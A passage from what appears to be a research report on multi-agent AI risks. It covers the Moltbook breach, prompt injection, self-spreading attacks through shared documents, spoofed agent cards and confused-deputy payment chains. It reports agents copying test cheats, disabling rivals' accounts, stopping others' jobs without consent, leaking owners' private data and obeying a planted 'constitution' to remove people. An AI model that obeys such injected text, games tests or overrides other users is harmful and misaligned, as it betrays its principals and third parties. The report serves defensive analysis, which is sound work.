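Much of the evidence against that reading came from a security failure. Researchers at the security company Wiz found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is harmless if the database restricts what each user can see, but Moltbook had not turned those restrictions on, so anyone could read the whole database and alter posts. In *Hacking Moltbook*, Wiz's account of the discovery, Nagli (2026) reported that the flaw exposed 1.5 million agent keys, about 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages, some of which contained passwords to other services. Moltbook fixed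 the flaw within hours of Wiz reporting it.

The database also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook had no limit on how many accounts a person could register and no way to check that an account belonged to an AI. A person could create thousands of "agents" with a simple script, or write posts by hand and send them with an agent's key.

At least one person used the flaw to post as an agent. The post that most alarmed the public appeared to show agents planning an encrypted channel that humans could not read. Researchers established that a person had written it under an agent's credentials, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'*. Schlicht, who said that an AI assistant had written all the site's code, acknowledged the flaw and reset every agent's key.

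In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to separate human influence from the agents' own activity. An OpenClaw agent left alone wakes at regular intervals, while an owner who keeps prompting it makes the timing uneven. For tens of thousands of accounts, Li calculated how much the gaps between posts varied relative to their average length. Only a minority posted with clearly machine-like regularity. Li also traced six of the most widely spread episodes and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. Four accounts produced about a third of all comments.

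The method measures only timing. An owner can write a personality that tells an agent to preach a religion, then leave it to post on schedule, and Li would count that agent as autonomous. An agent whose computer sleeps at night would look irregular even if nobody were steering it. The study is therefore better evidence that people started the famous episodes than of the exact share of agents under human direction.

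The agents also conversed less than one might expect from the number of comments. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) examined the site's first three and a half days, covering 6,159 active agents, 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. More than 93% of the comments received no reply, and about a third of all messages were exact copies of a few templates.

### Attacks, instructions and corrections

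Prompt injection appeared on Moltbook within its first 72 hours. For their *Risk Assessment Report*, Riegler and Gautam (2026), of the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, collected 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from that period. They found that 506 posts, or 2.6%, contained hidden instructions aimed at agents reading them. Measuring how many of these attempts succeeded would require the records of the agents that read the posts, which were on thousands of private computers. The rate also comes from three chaotic days when many visitors were testing what they could get away with.

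Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, measured how often agents tell one another to do things. They searched 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents for words and phrases from a prepared list, and found action-inducing language in 18.4% of posts. That is about seven times the rate of hidden instructions that Riegler and Gautam found, mostly because the two studies counted different things. A word list picks up a helpful tip on installing software as readily as an instruction to delete files. Agents on Moltbook often read text telling them to act, and perhaps most of it was innocent, so an agent could not have protected itself by treating every instruction as an attack.

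The same study contains the main evidence that agents correct one another. Most replies were neutral, but posts with action-inducing language were significantly more likely than others to draw a reply warning against something unsafe. Hostile replies were rare for both kinds of post. This is encouraging because some agents moderated others even though nobody had built a system for them to do so.

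This is weak evidence for relying on such warnings, though. The sample has fewer than one comment for every six posts, so it cannot contain warnings on most of the risky posts. A warning also comes too late for an agent that has already read and obeyed the post. The agent that gives the warning cannot remove the post or penalise its author. Given what Wiz and Li found, people may have written some of the warnings.

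### After the sale to Meta

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 for an undisclosed sum. DW reported that Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* says existing customers could keep using the site "temporarily", which suggests that Meta did not buy it for the discussions.

Vishal Shah, a Meta executive, gave a different reason. In a post that The Decoder quotes, Shah credited Moltbook's team with "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". This overstates what the verification achieved. Publishing a code on X connected an agent's account to a person's account, but it did not show that the person was who they seemed to be, or that software had written the posts. While the database was open, anyone could also take over a verified agent. Still, a registry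 that reliably tied agents to their owners would be valuable to a company about to send millions of agents to other people's websites.

### How far the case carries over

Moltbook was less decentralised than its reputation suggested. Thousands of people controlled the agents, but one small company held the accounts, the keys and almost all of the messages. Its worst failure was a mistake in an ordinary web database, a kind of mistake that predates AI agents. Centralisation made the mistake so damaging, but it also let Schlicht fix the problem by resetting every key at once. In a network with no operator, each owner would have had to hear about the problem and replace their own key.

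Moltbook's rates of attack and risky instructions should not be applied to commercial services. Its users were experimenting, registration was free, and disruptive posts had no consequences for their authors. A bank or marketplace can require a contract or deposit and expel an agent that misbehaves. But attackers may make money by tricking a shopping agent, whereas tricking an agent on Moltbook usually gained them little beyond amusement. Commercial services could therefore see fewer but more careful attacks.

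Of the findings from Moltbook, the agents' corrections of each other seem the least likely to carry over to commercial services. Agents on Moltbook had no stake in each other's mistakes, so they lost nothing by giving a warning. If a hotel's booking agent notices that a traveller's assistant is about to accept bad terms, it has a commercial reason to stay quiet, unless its owner or the law requires it to speak up.

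The comparison also depends on the type of commercial agent. The tightly scoped agents that Reid and colleagues found in industry read limited material and can do few things, so their operators can learn little from Moltbook. Personal agents such as Muse and Dots are much more like the OpenClaw agents that posted there. They belong to individuals, work without constant supervision, have access to their owners' email and accounts, and read whatever strangers have put on the pages they visit.

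## How can one organisation's agent compromise another's?

An agent can compromise another organisation's agent by sending it text, because a language model cannot reliably separate the information it reads from the instructions it should follow. Well-written ordinary software keeps the two apart. For example, a hotel's database stores a guest's name as data, and the software never runs that name as a command. A language model receives its principal's instructions, a web page and a stranger's message as one sequence of text, and infers from the wording which parts to act on. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, argue that prompt injection follows from this design, so developers cannot remove it as they would an ordinary bug. OpenAI has said much the same about AI browsers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT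 Atlas* (2025).

The problem is harder when agents deal with each other. An agent that summarises web pages could in principle ignore every instruction in them, but the hotel's booking agent exists to act on requests from strangers, so it has to work out which requests the sender is entitled to make. Its provider cannot inspect the agent that wrote the message or find out what that agent had read.

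### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

An attacker can write text that instructs an agent to pass the same text on to every agent it deals with. Reid and colleagues call this cascading infection, and credit Lee and Tiwari (2024) with an earlier name, "prompt infection". The attacker has to reach only one agent and does not need to choose the later victims.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested whether an attack could spread between assistants that never message each other. Each simulated person had an assistant running on OpenClaw, with its own memory file and workspace. The people asked their assistants to read, write and edit documents, which they then shared. Each of the 36 test settings had 3 to 12 assistants and one starting document that contained the attack. A compromised assistant stored the attacker's goal in memory, along with an instruction to send each new document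 through an outside service run by the attacker. That service put a fresh copy of the attack into the document before the next person's assistant read it.

| Model | Assistants that stored the attacker's goal | Clean assistants that adopted the goal after reading an infected document | Runs in which the goal passed through at least four assistants in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 69% | 24% |
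| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 76% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 94% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 76% |

These conditions favoured the attacker. All the assistants in a setting ran on the same model, and the researchers had tuned the attack to that model in separate practice settings. This took 4,002 trial jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped a similar search against Grok 4.6 because of the cost, after 571 jobs had produced no reliable attack. The results also depend on the outside service. Without it, each assistant must reproduce the attack from memory, and the text degrades as they summarise and paraphrase it. A company can block the service by letting its assistants contact only approved addresses.

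Once an attack is circulating, it is hard to clear, because an assistant whose memory has been wiped can be reinfected by reading another infected document. In a simulation with 30 assistants, one document accounted for 22 of the 30 infections.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) are less worried. In *Mind Viruses*, they call the risk "real but currently limited". They used a language model to evolve messages that persuade an agent to adopt an idea or take an action, and then to persuade the next agent to do the same. They passed these messages along chains of agents that met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting. Some messages kept spreading at a steady rate. But adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions almost stopped them, even when the researchers evolved new messages to overcome it. On a local copy of Moltbook,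 the same method failed to produce a message that spread well. The researchers also searched real Moltbook posts and found several attempts, but none that spread very successfully.

Much of the difference between the two studies' results probably comes from the channel through which the attack spread. In *Mind Viruses*, an agent had to persuade a stranger in conversation, and agents became more suspicious when they believed they were on a social network. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the assistants read documents at their own users' request, and the outside service repaired each copy. Companies routinely exchange documents, so the second study is closer to their situation, although few would run identical assistants with unrestricted internet access.

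*Agents of Chaos* shows how an agent that resists obvious attacks can still be compromised by a subtler one. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents that had email, chat and control of their own computers. They were looking for examples of failure, so their results do not give failure rates. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for a chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher later added new rules to the document, and Ash followed them, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the server. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. When a different researcher asked an agent to broadcast disguised instructions to other agents, it decoded them and refused. The constitution had looked harmless when Ash accepted it, so a check at that point would have found nothing.

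Neither organisation can easily notice such an infection. The sender's records show that its agent shared a document as usual. The recipient may see only what Reid and colleagues call "a small local anomaly", such as an unexpected call to an outside service. Someone would have to combine the two sets of records to see the connection.

The simplest defence is **filtering** software, which strips hidden text from incoming material and blocks anything that resembles a known attack. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that an off-the-shelf classifier, which checked each item before the assistant saved it to memory, caught every infected memory from the main attack. It also wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. That false alarm rate is high for a business whose partners send it requests all day, and an attacker who knows about the filter can try other wording.

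A reader agent gives more protection. It reads outside material and passes a paraphrase to a second agent that can act. The reader cannot act, so an injected command cannot make it send a payment. But the acting agent still relies on what the reader reports, and a compromised reader could describe a non-refundable room as refundable. A provider can limit the reader's output to fixed fields, such as price, dates and cancellation terms, which leave little room for hidden instructions but can still contain false values.

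**Minimal permissions** limit the damage when both of these fail. An agent that can search for rooms but not pay for them cannot lose its principal's money directly, though it may still pass the attack to an agent that can make payments.

### False agent cards

An attacker can also act earlier, while a client agent is choosing which agent to deal with. Agent cards and registry entries contain free text, and a language model often selects the agent for a job. An attacker can therefore deceive the client by putting a false claim in a card, for example that it belongs to a hotel chain's official booking agent. The attacker can also include text that the client's model treats as an instruction to choose the attacker's agent.

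*We Have All the Cards* (2026) classifies card manipulation into ten types. It also describes earlier experiments in a controlled test system, where altered cards led coordinating agents to send requests to an attacker's address. To publish a false card, an attacker needs only a web domain and a registry that will list the card. Altering somebody else's card is harder because it requires access to the provider's website or the registry's records.

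In the hotel case, the search agent might choose an impostor's card and send the impostor the traveller's details. The impostor could return a convincing confirmation and mark the task as completed. The search company would see what looked like a successful booking, and the real hotel would know nothing until the guest arrived.

Reliable success rates for such attacks are scarce. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) cites a figure of up to 70% for spoofing in peer-to-peer discovery, where agents learn about each other directly. This figure is a poor guide to A2A because it is a maximum taken from other work and because A2A clients usually fetch a card from the provider's own web domain. The paper also criticises A2A for not requiring signatures. Version 1.0, released later, still leaves them optional.

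A signature protects a card against tampering but does not guarantee that its text is true. An impostor with a domain that resembles the hotel's can sign a false card with its own valid key. Even the real provider's card can exaggerate what the agent does, or contain an injected instruction if an attacker has compromised the provider.

*We Have All the Cards* therefore proposes SecCard, a tool that checks a card before the client's first request. This can catch a suspicious description, but a dishonest agent may still have an honest-looking card. A company can avoid most of the danger by dealing only with counterparties its staff have approved, but it would then give up dealing with strangers.

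### Misuse of an agent's own authority

An attacker can persuade an agent to use its credentials on the attacker's behalf, without having to steal them. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the original example, in which a compiler had permission to write to a protected directory. A user who had no right to change a billing file in that directory told the compiler to save its output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

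An AI agent can be led to misuse its access in at least two ways. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent to list everyone's salary, and the agent uses its own access to answer. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a case in which the user is legitimate, but outside text redirects the agent.

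The second kind can pass through several organisations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) follows one such attack step by step:

1. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. One of the emails contains a request for a payment.
3. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent, without mentioning that the user authorised it only to read.
4. The finance agent makes the payment with a valid credential.
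5. The payment service checks the credential and accepts it.

The attacker needed only to send an email. If different companies run the agents, the first company logs a message to a known partner, and the finance agent's operator sees a request from a trusted client. The payment service can confirm who is calling but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

*Agents of Chaos* reports that researchers obtained similar results by making requests to agents. The agents ran commands for people who did not own them, and one agent, Ash, gave such a person a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. In another test, a researcher changed their display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed the trick in the channel where they had been talking, because the researcher's account number had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no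 record of its earlier suspicion. There, Ash accepted the name, deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative control. If one of a company's agents refuses an attacker, the attacker could likewise try another, unless the company shares warnings between its agents.

The best defence is to limit the authority passed on at each handover. The traveller's assistant could give the search agent permission to arrange one refundable booking for less than 600 euros. The search agent could then pass on all or part of that permission, but no more. If the payment service enforces the limit, it will reject a charge of 900 euros whatever the agents have read or said. Unlike a filter, this works even when no model detects the attack. However, every service in the chain has to be able to interpret and check the limits, and A2A leaves it to the parties to define the scope of an approval.

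Narrow permissions also do not ensure that a permitted action is a good one. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that limits on authority fail against some attacks unless the system also controls content. For example, an assistant with the necessary permission to message the hotel could include the traveller's passport number when the hotel does not need it. An attacker could also steer the assistant towards a poor room at 590 euros that satisfies every limit the traveller set.

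### Private information in ordinary conversation

Agents can disclose private information without being attacked. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) measured how often this happens in a simulated version of Moltbook. Each of the 2,533 agents had an invented owner with about 97 private details, on subjects such as health, money and employment. The agents ran on three OpenAI models and posted freely for 25 simulated days. Another model then compared each post and reply with the owner's profile.

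About 2,500 of the 111,209 posts and replies revealed something private. Replies did so 12.8% of the time when they followed another revealing reply and 1.6% of the time otherwise. Priyanshu and colleagues attribute this eightfold difference to social influence, but the topic of conversation may account for part of it. More than 16% of messages in the community for introductions revealed private details, compared with under 2% in some technical communities. Revealing replies would therefore tend to appear together even if the agents had no effect on each other.

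In a second experiment, the researchers placed one agent at a time in a frozen copy of the site. In most runs, they had added popular posts in which other agents talked about their owners. They tested seven models from OpenAI and Google in 7,000 runs, half of which included an instruction not to disclose private information. The instruction reduced the number of revealing messages from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o.

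Priyanshu and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound, since the judging model could misclassify a harmless remark as a disclosure. The agents also had their owners' full profiles and little to do except socialise. An agent with a narrow commercial task would have fewer details to reveal and less reason to mention them. The experiment provides stronger evidence about the effect of the instruction than about how often agents disclose data, because it tested the same models on the same site with and without the instruction. A provider that relies on a line in the prompt to protect customers' data is taking a considerable risk with some models.

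A counterparty can also get information by asking for something that contains it. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent refused to give a researcher the social security number in its owner's email. When the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent provided it, including the number and bank and medical details.

In the hotel case, the booking agent might ask about the traveller's budget and whether the dates could change. A talkative assistant could answer that the limit is 600 euros and that the traveller has a hospital appointment nearby. The hotel could then raise its price to 599 euros. Neither provider would see anything in its log that looked like a breach, since the booking agent's provider would see a useful sales conversation and the assistant's provider would see a polite exchange that ended in a booking. Even if the assistant's provider did notice the disclosure, it could not take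 the information back.

Signed cards and reader agents do little to prevent this, because the assistant itself sends out the information. A filter on outgoing messages can recognise a card or passport number, but it is much less likely to recognise that a preference for a particular street reveals an illness. The surest protection is to give the assistant only the details that the booking requires, although personal assistants are useful largely because they know more than that. Reid and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that certify one fact and conceal the rest, such as a proof that a customer has sufficient funds that does not disclose the account balance. An assistant could use one to show that it can pay the hotel's price without revealing its spending limit. Such proofs work only for facts that someone has thought to certify in advance.

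### Is it enough to secure each agent?

Every component in the invoice attack could pass a test when tested alone. The first agent never made a payment, the finance agent accepted requests only from a trusted partner, and the payment service checked the credential. The failure came from the missing "read only" condition at the handover, which a test of any single agent could easily fail to detect. Reid and colleagues want organisations to test their agents together, with one deliberately compromised, because tests of single agents cannot reliably show how an attack spreads.

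Agreement between agents can also give false assurance. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both correctly rejected it, but they checked by asking the owner's chat account, which was one of the accounts the email said had been taken over. They then treated each other's agreement as further confirmation. If the email had been true, both agents would have trusted the impostor's reply.

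A sceptic could reply that none of this requires a new kind of security. Engineers have long assumed that incoming data may be hostile and that any component may fail, so they restrict what each component can do. *DelegateGuard* calls its mechanisms for narrowing permissions classical. Digital signatures and lists of approved internet addresses also predate language models. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) argues that prompt instructions are insufficient and that developers have to build safety into the system's structure, which a conventional security engineer would also recommend.

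The experiments give this view some support. In the larger simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each assistant infected early on passed the attack to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. An outbreak tends to die out when this number falls below one. A defence that halved transmission would reduce it to about 0.65 to 1.05, so imperfect protection of individual agents could still protect the network. As with vaccination, the benefit depends on how many organisations adopt the defence, and a company cannot make its counterparties adopt it unless they have agreed to common rules.

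Ordinary engineering therefore works best against harms that someone can describe in advance as forbidden actions, such as a charge above the traveller's limit. It is much less effective when the harm lies in the meaning of a permitted message, such as the assistant telling the hotel about the hospital appointment.

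## What goes wrong when no agent has been attacked?

Agents can harm their principals or third parties even when every agent is working as its provider intended. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. In conflict, their goals differ, and they reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for anyone else. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, as when rival sellers' agents keep prices high.

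One sale can involve both miscoordination and conflict. A traveller and a hotel both lose if they misunderstand each other about the dates, but they want different prices. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as models get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing its own principal's interests.

### Whose agents took part in the experiments

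Most of the evidence comes from experiments, and its value to a service provider depends on whose agents took part. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) and *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams with a common task, of the kind a single company would run. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each simulated user had a separate agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated customers' agents buying from competing businesses' agents. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) covers several kinds of simulation. Only *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) involved an exchange of real goods.

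| Study | Whom the agents acted for | Real goods or money | Relevance to decentralised services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaid | One team | No | Indirect: rivals rarely see each other's work |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | One team | No | Indirect: one manager assigned all the work |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Separate users sharing a service | No | Close, though the users were not rival companies |
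| Bansal and colleagues | Customers and competing businesses | No | Close, though one platform carried every message |
| Anthropic's simulations | Competing sellers in one test, mostly teams in the others | No | Close for the sellers, indirect for the rest |
| Anthropic's Project Deal | Individual employees of one company | Yes, in one of four runs | Close, though Anthropic ran every agent |

None of these experiments used agents that rival companies had built and operated themselves.

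### Two readings of one term

Suppose the hotel's booking agent enters "refundable" in the field for cancellation terms. The search agent may take this to mean that the traveller can get the money back until the day of arrival, while the hotel may mean a credit towards a later stay for guests who cancel two weeks ahead. Both agents have followed their own companies' definitions, and both logs look correct. Nobody discovers the problem until the traveller cancels, and by then the two sides have opposite interests in how to settle it.

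Hammond and colleagues produced a failure of this kind in a driving simulation. They trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together, the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment used GPT-3.5, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents. But better driving would not have prevented the failure, because each model was following its rule.

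Talking might have helped, and current agents are good at it. But an agent first has to notice that there is something to ask about, and a familiar word such as "refundable" gives it little reason to ask.

*Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points to a lack of formal contracts. Older web services publish exact definitions of what they accept and return, whereas agents advertise their abilities in ordinary language, in descriptions that are neither verified nor binding. Travel companies could agree on what terms such as "refundable" mean, but they can only define the terms they think of in advance.

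### Errors along a chain

A longer delegation chain gives errors more places to start. Take four agents in sequence, such as the assistant, the search agent, the booking agent and an agent at the payment service. Assume that each does its step correctly 98% of the time, that no agent repairs an earlier mistake, and that errors are independent, so a mistake by one agent makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. The chance that the whole booking is right is then:

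0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.922

If a booking depends on four agents that are each right 98% of the time, and their failures are independent, it will succeed about 92% of the time. Out of 10,000 bookings, roughly 780 would go wrong, although each provider could truthfully report that its own agent fails in only 2% of cases. With ten agents, the success rate would fall to about 82%. To bring the four-agent chain back up to 98%, each agent would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

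The 98% figure is an assumption. Beheshti and colleagues say that no established framework measures reliability or accuracy across chained agents, so a provider cannot look up the true figure for a chain that crosses several companies. A real chain may do better than the calculation if a later agent questions an impossible date, or worse if agents handle incorrect requests less reliably than correct ones. Reid and colleagues observe that early errors compound at every later step in long plans whose quality is hard to check.

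Agents can also fail to pass on what they know. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. All four agents had some facts in common, which pointed to the wrong option. Each agent also had facts of its own, and together these pointed to the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

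These agents all had the goal of finding the right answer. A chain of agents from different companies would probably share less information, because each company would have commercial reasons to keep some facts private.

### Agents that share a model

Agents that run on the same model are unlikely to make independent errors, because wording that confuses one is likely to confuse the others. This can make the chain more reliable on average. If the same 2% of bookings confused all four agents, the chain would succeed 98% of the time, compared with 92% if their errors were independent.

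Checking one agent's work with another is less effective when both make the same mistakes. Suppose a provider has a second agent check the first, and each misses a problem in 2% of cases. Over 10,000 bookings, if their errors are independent, both miss the problem in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of cases, or 4 bookings. If their errors are identical, the second agent catches none of the first's mistakes, and 200 bookings go wrong. Under A2A, a provider does not see which model its counterparty uses, so it may not know that another company's check repeats its own.

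Agents that share a model also tend to make the same errors at the same time. If a hotel chain rewords its cancellation terms in a way that one popular model misreads, every assistant using that model could start making the same mistake that day.

Anthropic found that agents built on one model behaved very similarly. In an early software project, 18 of 30 agents started at the same time chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their copy of the code. In another test, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. The system became almost useless because all the agents did this, whereas one agent would have been a nuisance.

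Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different instructions and histories and will not all run on Claude. That seems right, but only a few companies make the leading models, so two firms that have never dealt with each other may still depend on the same model.

### Shortcuts that spread and problems that nobody owns

Agents can pick up bad practices from each other without anyone sending them a malicious instruction. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, all on programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. Agents could report the fault, and their instructions forbade writing code merely to pass the test.

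When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of what each had submitted. There, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but agents could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 that saw a cheat in the record cheated.

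Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no submission carried a label. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, the overall cheating rate was 12% with warnings from honest agents and 30% without them. Warnings were much less effective when the record showed that an earlier cheat had been accepted. In a separate team experiment, 82% of warned agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the record showed no verdict.

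Cheating does not always spread this way. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time, and no agent cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Companies also rarely show competitors their agents' work. A marketplace that publishes winning offers would be more like the shared record in Vaid's study. If a hotel's agent wins bookings by falsely claiming that only one room is left, other hotels' agents might copy it, though Vaid did not test sales. Hiding the offer would probably work better than leaving it up with a warning.

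Teams can also neglect a problem that a single agent would have dealt with. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In the standard human example, each bystander in a crowd assumes that someone else will call for help. Srinivasan and colleagues tested it by asking either one agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

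The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average, but it could not do both. There were 28 cases among the 100 test patients, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Sending the other 73 home at $500 each would bring the average to $1,445, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A provider therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from how safe the model is on its own, or from how the team did on a different task.

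In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program, discover that it missed patients, and fix it. These differences accounted for 84% of the safety gap in a statistical analysis. The explanation was weaker for the recommender. Many of the agents were following instructions to finish one part of the program and leave the other parts alone.

Group chat and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The most dependable remedy combined a safety lead who had authority to change anyone's code with a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. In the sepsis task, the lead helped mostly by getting the team to test and repair the program, while the specification seems to have made individual agents more cautious.

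Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models on cooperative teams. Responsibility is probably even easier to lose among separate companies, because an agent that notices a fault in another company's part has no authority to fix it. The hotel chain cannot appoint a safety lead over the traveller's assistant. A federation could require one in its rules, but an open environment has nobody to appoint one. Agents may not step in on their own either. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes a lack of evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm in one real incident.

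### Competition for a shared resource

Refundable rooms could cause a conflict. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. A travel assistant could do the same with refundable rooms, at no cost to the traveller. If most assistants did this, hotels would appear full while many rooms stayed empty, and hotels might respond by withdrawing refundable rates. Travellers as a group would then be worse off, even though each assistant had served its own user well.

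Earlier models handled shared resources badly. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues in which agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

Paliskara and colleagues tested newer models in a set-up closer to a real service. Across 77 scenarios, they compared a coordinator, a single agent serving every user, with a team in which each user had their own agent. In one group of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs.

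| Arrangement | Value achieved with Claude Opus 5, as a share of the best possible | The same with Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that could message each other | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that could not | 7% | 2% |

Larger teams often stalled. As the number of users rose from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents on OpenAI's and Qwen's models were less passive, but they stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, although the users whose jobs were stopped would probably have objected.

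In another group of scenarios, closer to the hotel case, several people's assistants arranged a joint food order, restaurant reservation or trip, and one person had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did. In at least 94% of completed team runs, someone had sent the request to the assistant that placed the order. But when that assistant placed the order, it had the message in its context in only 47% to 67% of runs, depending on the model.

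The researchers reran the failures with different remedies. Letting only a lead agent check out worked about as well as a plain rerun. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for a plain rerun. Adding a lead agent did help with the computing budget, because the agents had lacked someone to set priorities.

Decentralised services would find the coordinator hard to match because it sees everyone's requests, which customers of competing companies would not normally allow. The checkout block is more useful to these services, since a hotel can build it into its own booking system without controlling any of the visiting assistants.

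Conflict over a resource can also escalate. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The agents took each other's interference for deliberate obstruction. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote software that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Anthropic cautions that greater ability did not simply make agents more peaceful, because its most capable models often locked the others out before making peace.

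All three agents had administrative control of the same server, which no sensible company would give a competitor's agent. Sabotage of this kind is therefore unlikely between separate services. The misunderstanding that led to it is more plausible, since a company's agent could easily mistake another customer's competing order for an attack.

### Bargaining, speed and false claims

Bansal and colleagues simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent looked for a restaurant or contractor, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for one of their offers. The researchers scored a purchase as:

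benefit = value × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the purchase met all the customer's requirements and 0 otherwise. Value was twice the average price of the items. For a meal that usually costs $20, buying a suitable one for $18 therefore gave a benefit of $22, while buying an unsuitable one for $18 gave a loss of $18.

When the agents received only the three best matches, those running on GPT-4.1 came close to the best possible result. With 100 search results instead of three, total benefit fell by 4% for GPT-4o and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

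The agents also strongly preferred the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever taking the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that being first gave an advantage of 10 to 30 times, although it was 4.5 times in the mildest case. In such a market, a hotel would gain more from a faster agent than from a better room. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may wait to compare offers. Making an agent collect offers for a fixed period before accepting one would be an easy remedy to test.

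Some of the businesses lied in their descriptions, inventing awards and reviews or warning of food poisoning at competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, while GPT-4o and two smaller open models paid the dishonest businesses more often. But the researchers wrote the lies, so the experiment measures how easily buyers' agents are fooled, not how often a seller's agent would deceive someone without being told to.

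Evidence on unprompted falsehoods is more limited. In the joint bookings that Paliskara and colleagues studied, 58% of Opus 5 team runs contained at least one claim about a person that the agent's information did not support. Opus 5 also judged which claims were unsupported, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones. They also could not show that the false claims caused the failures. In bargaining, though, a hotel's agent that invents another interested guest can push up the price whether or not it meant to mislead.

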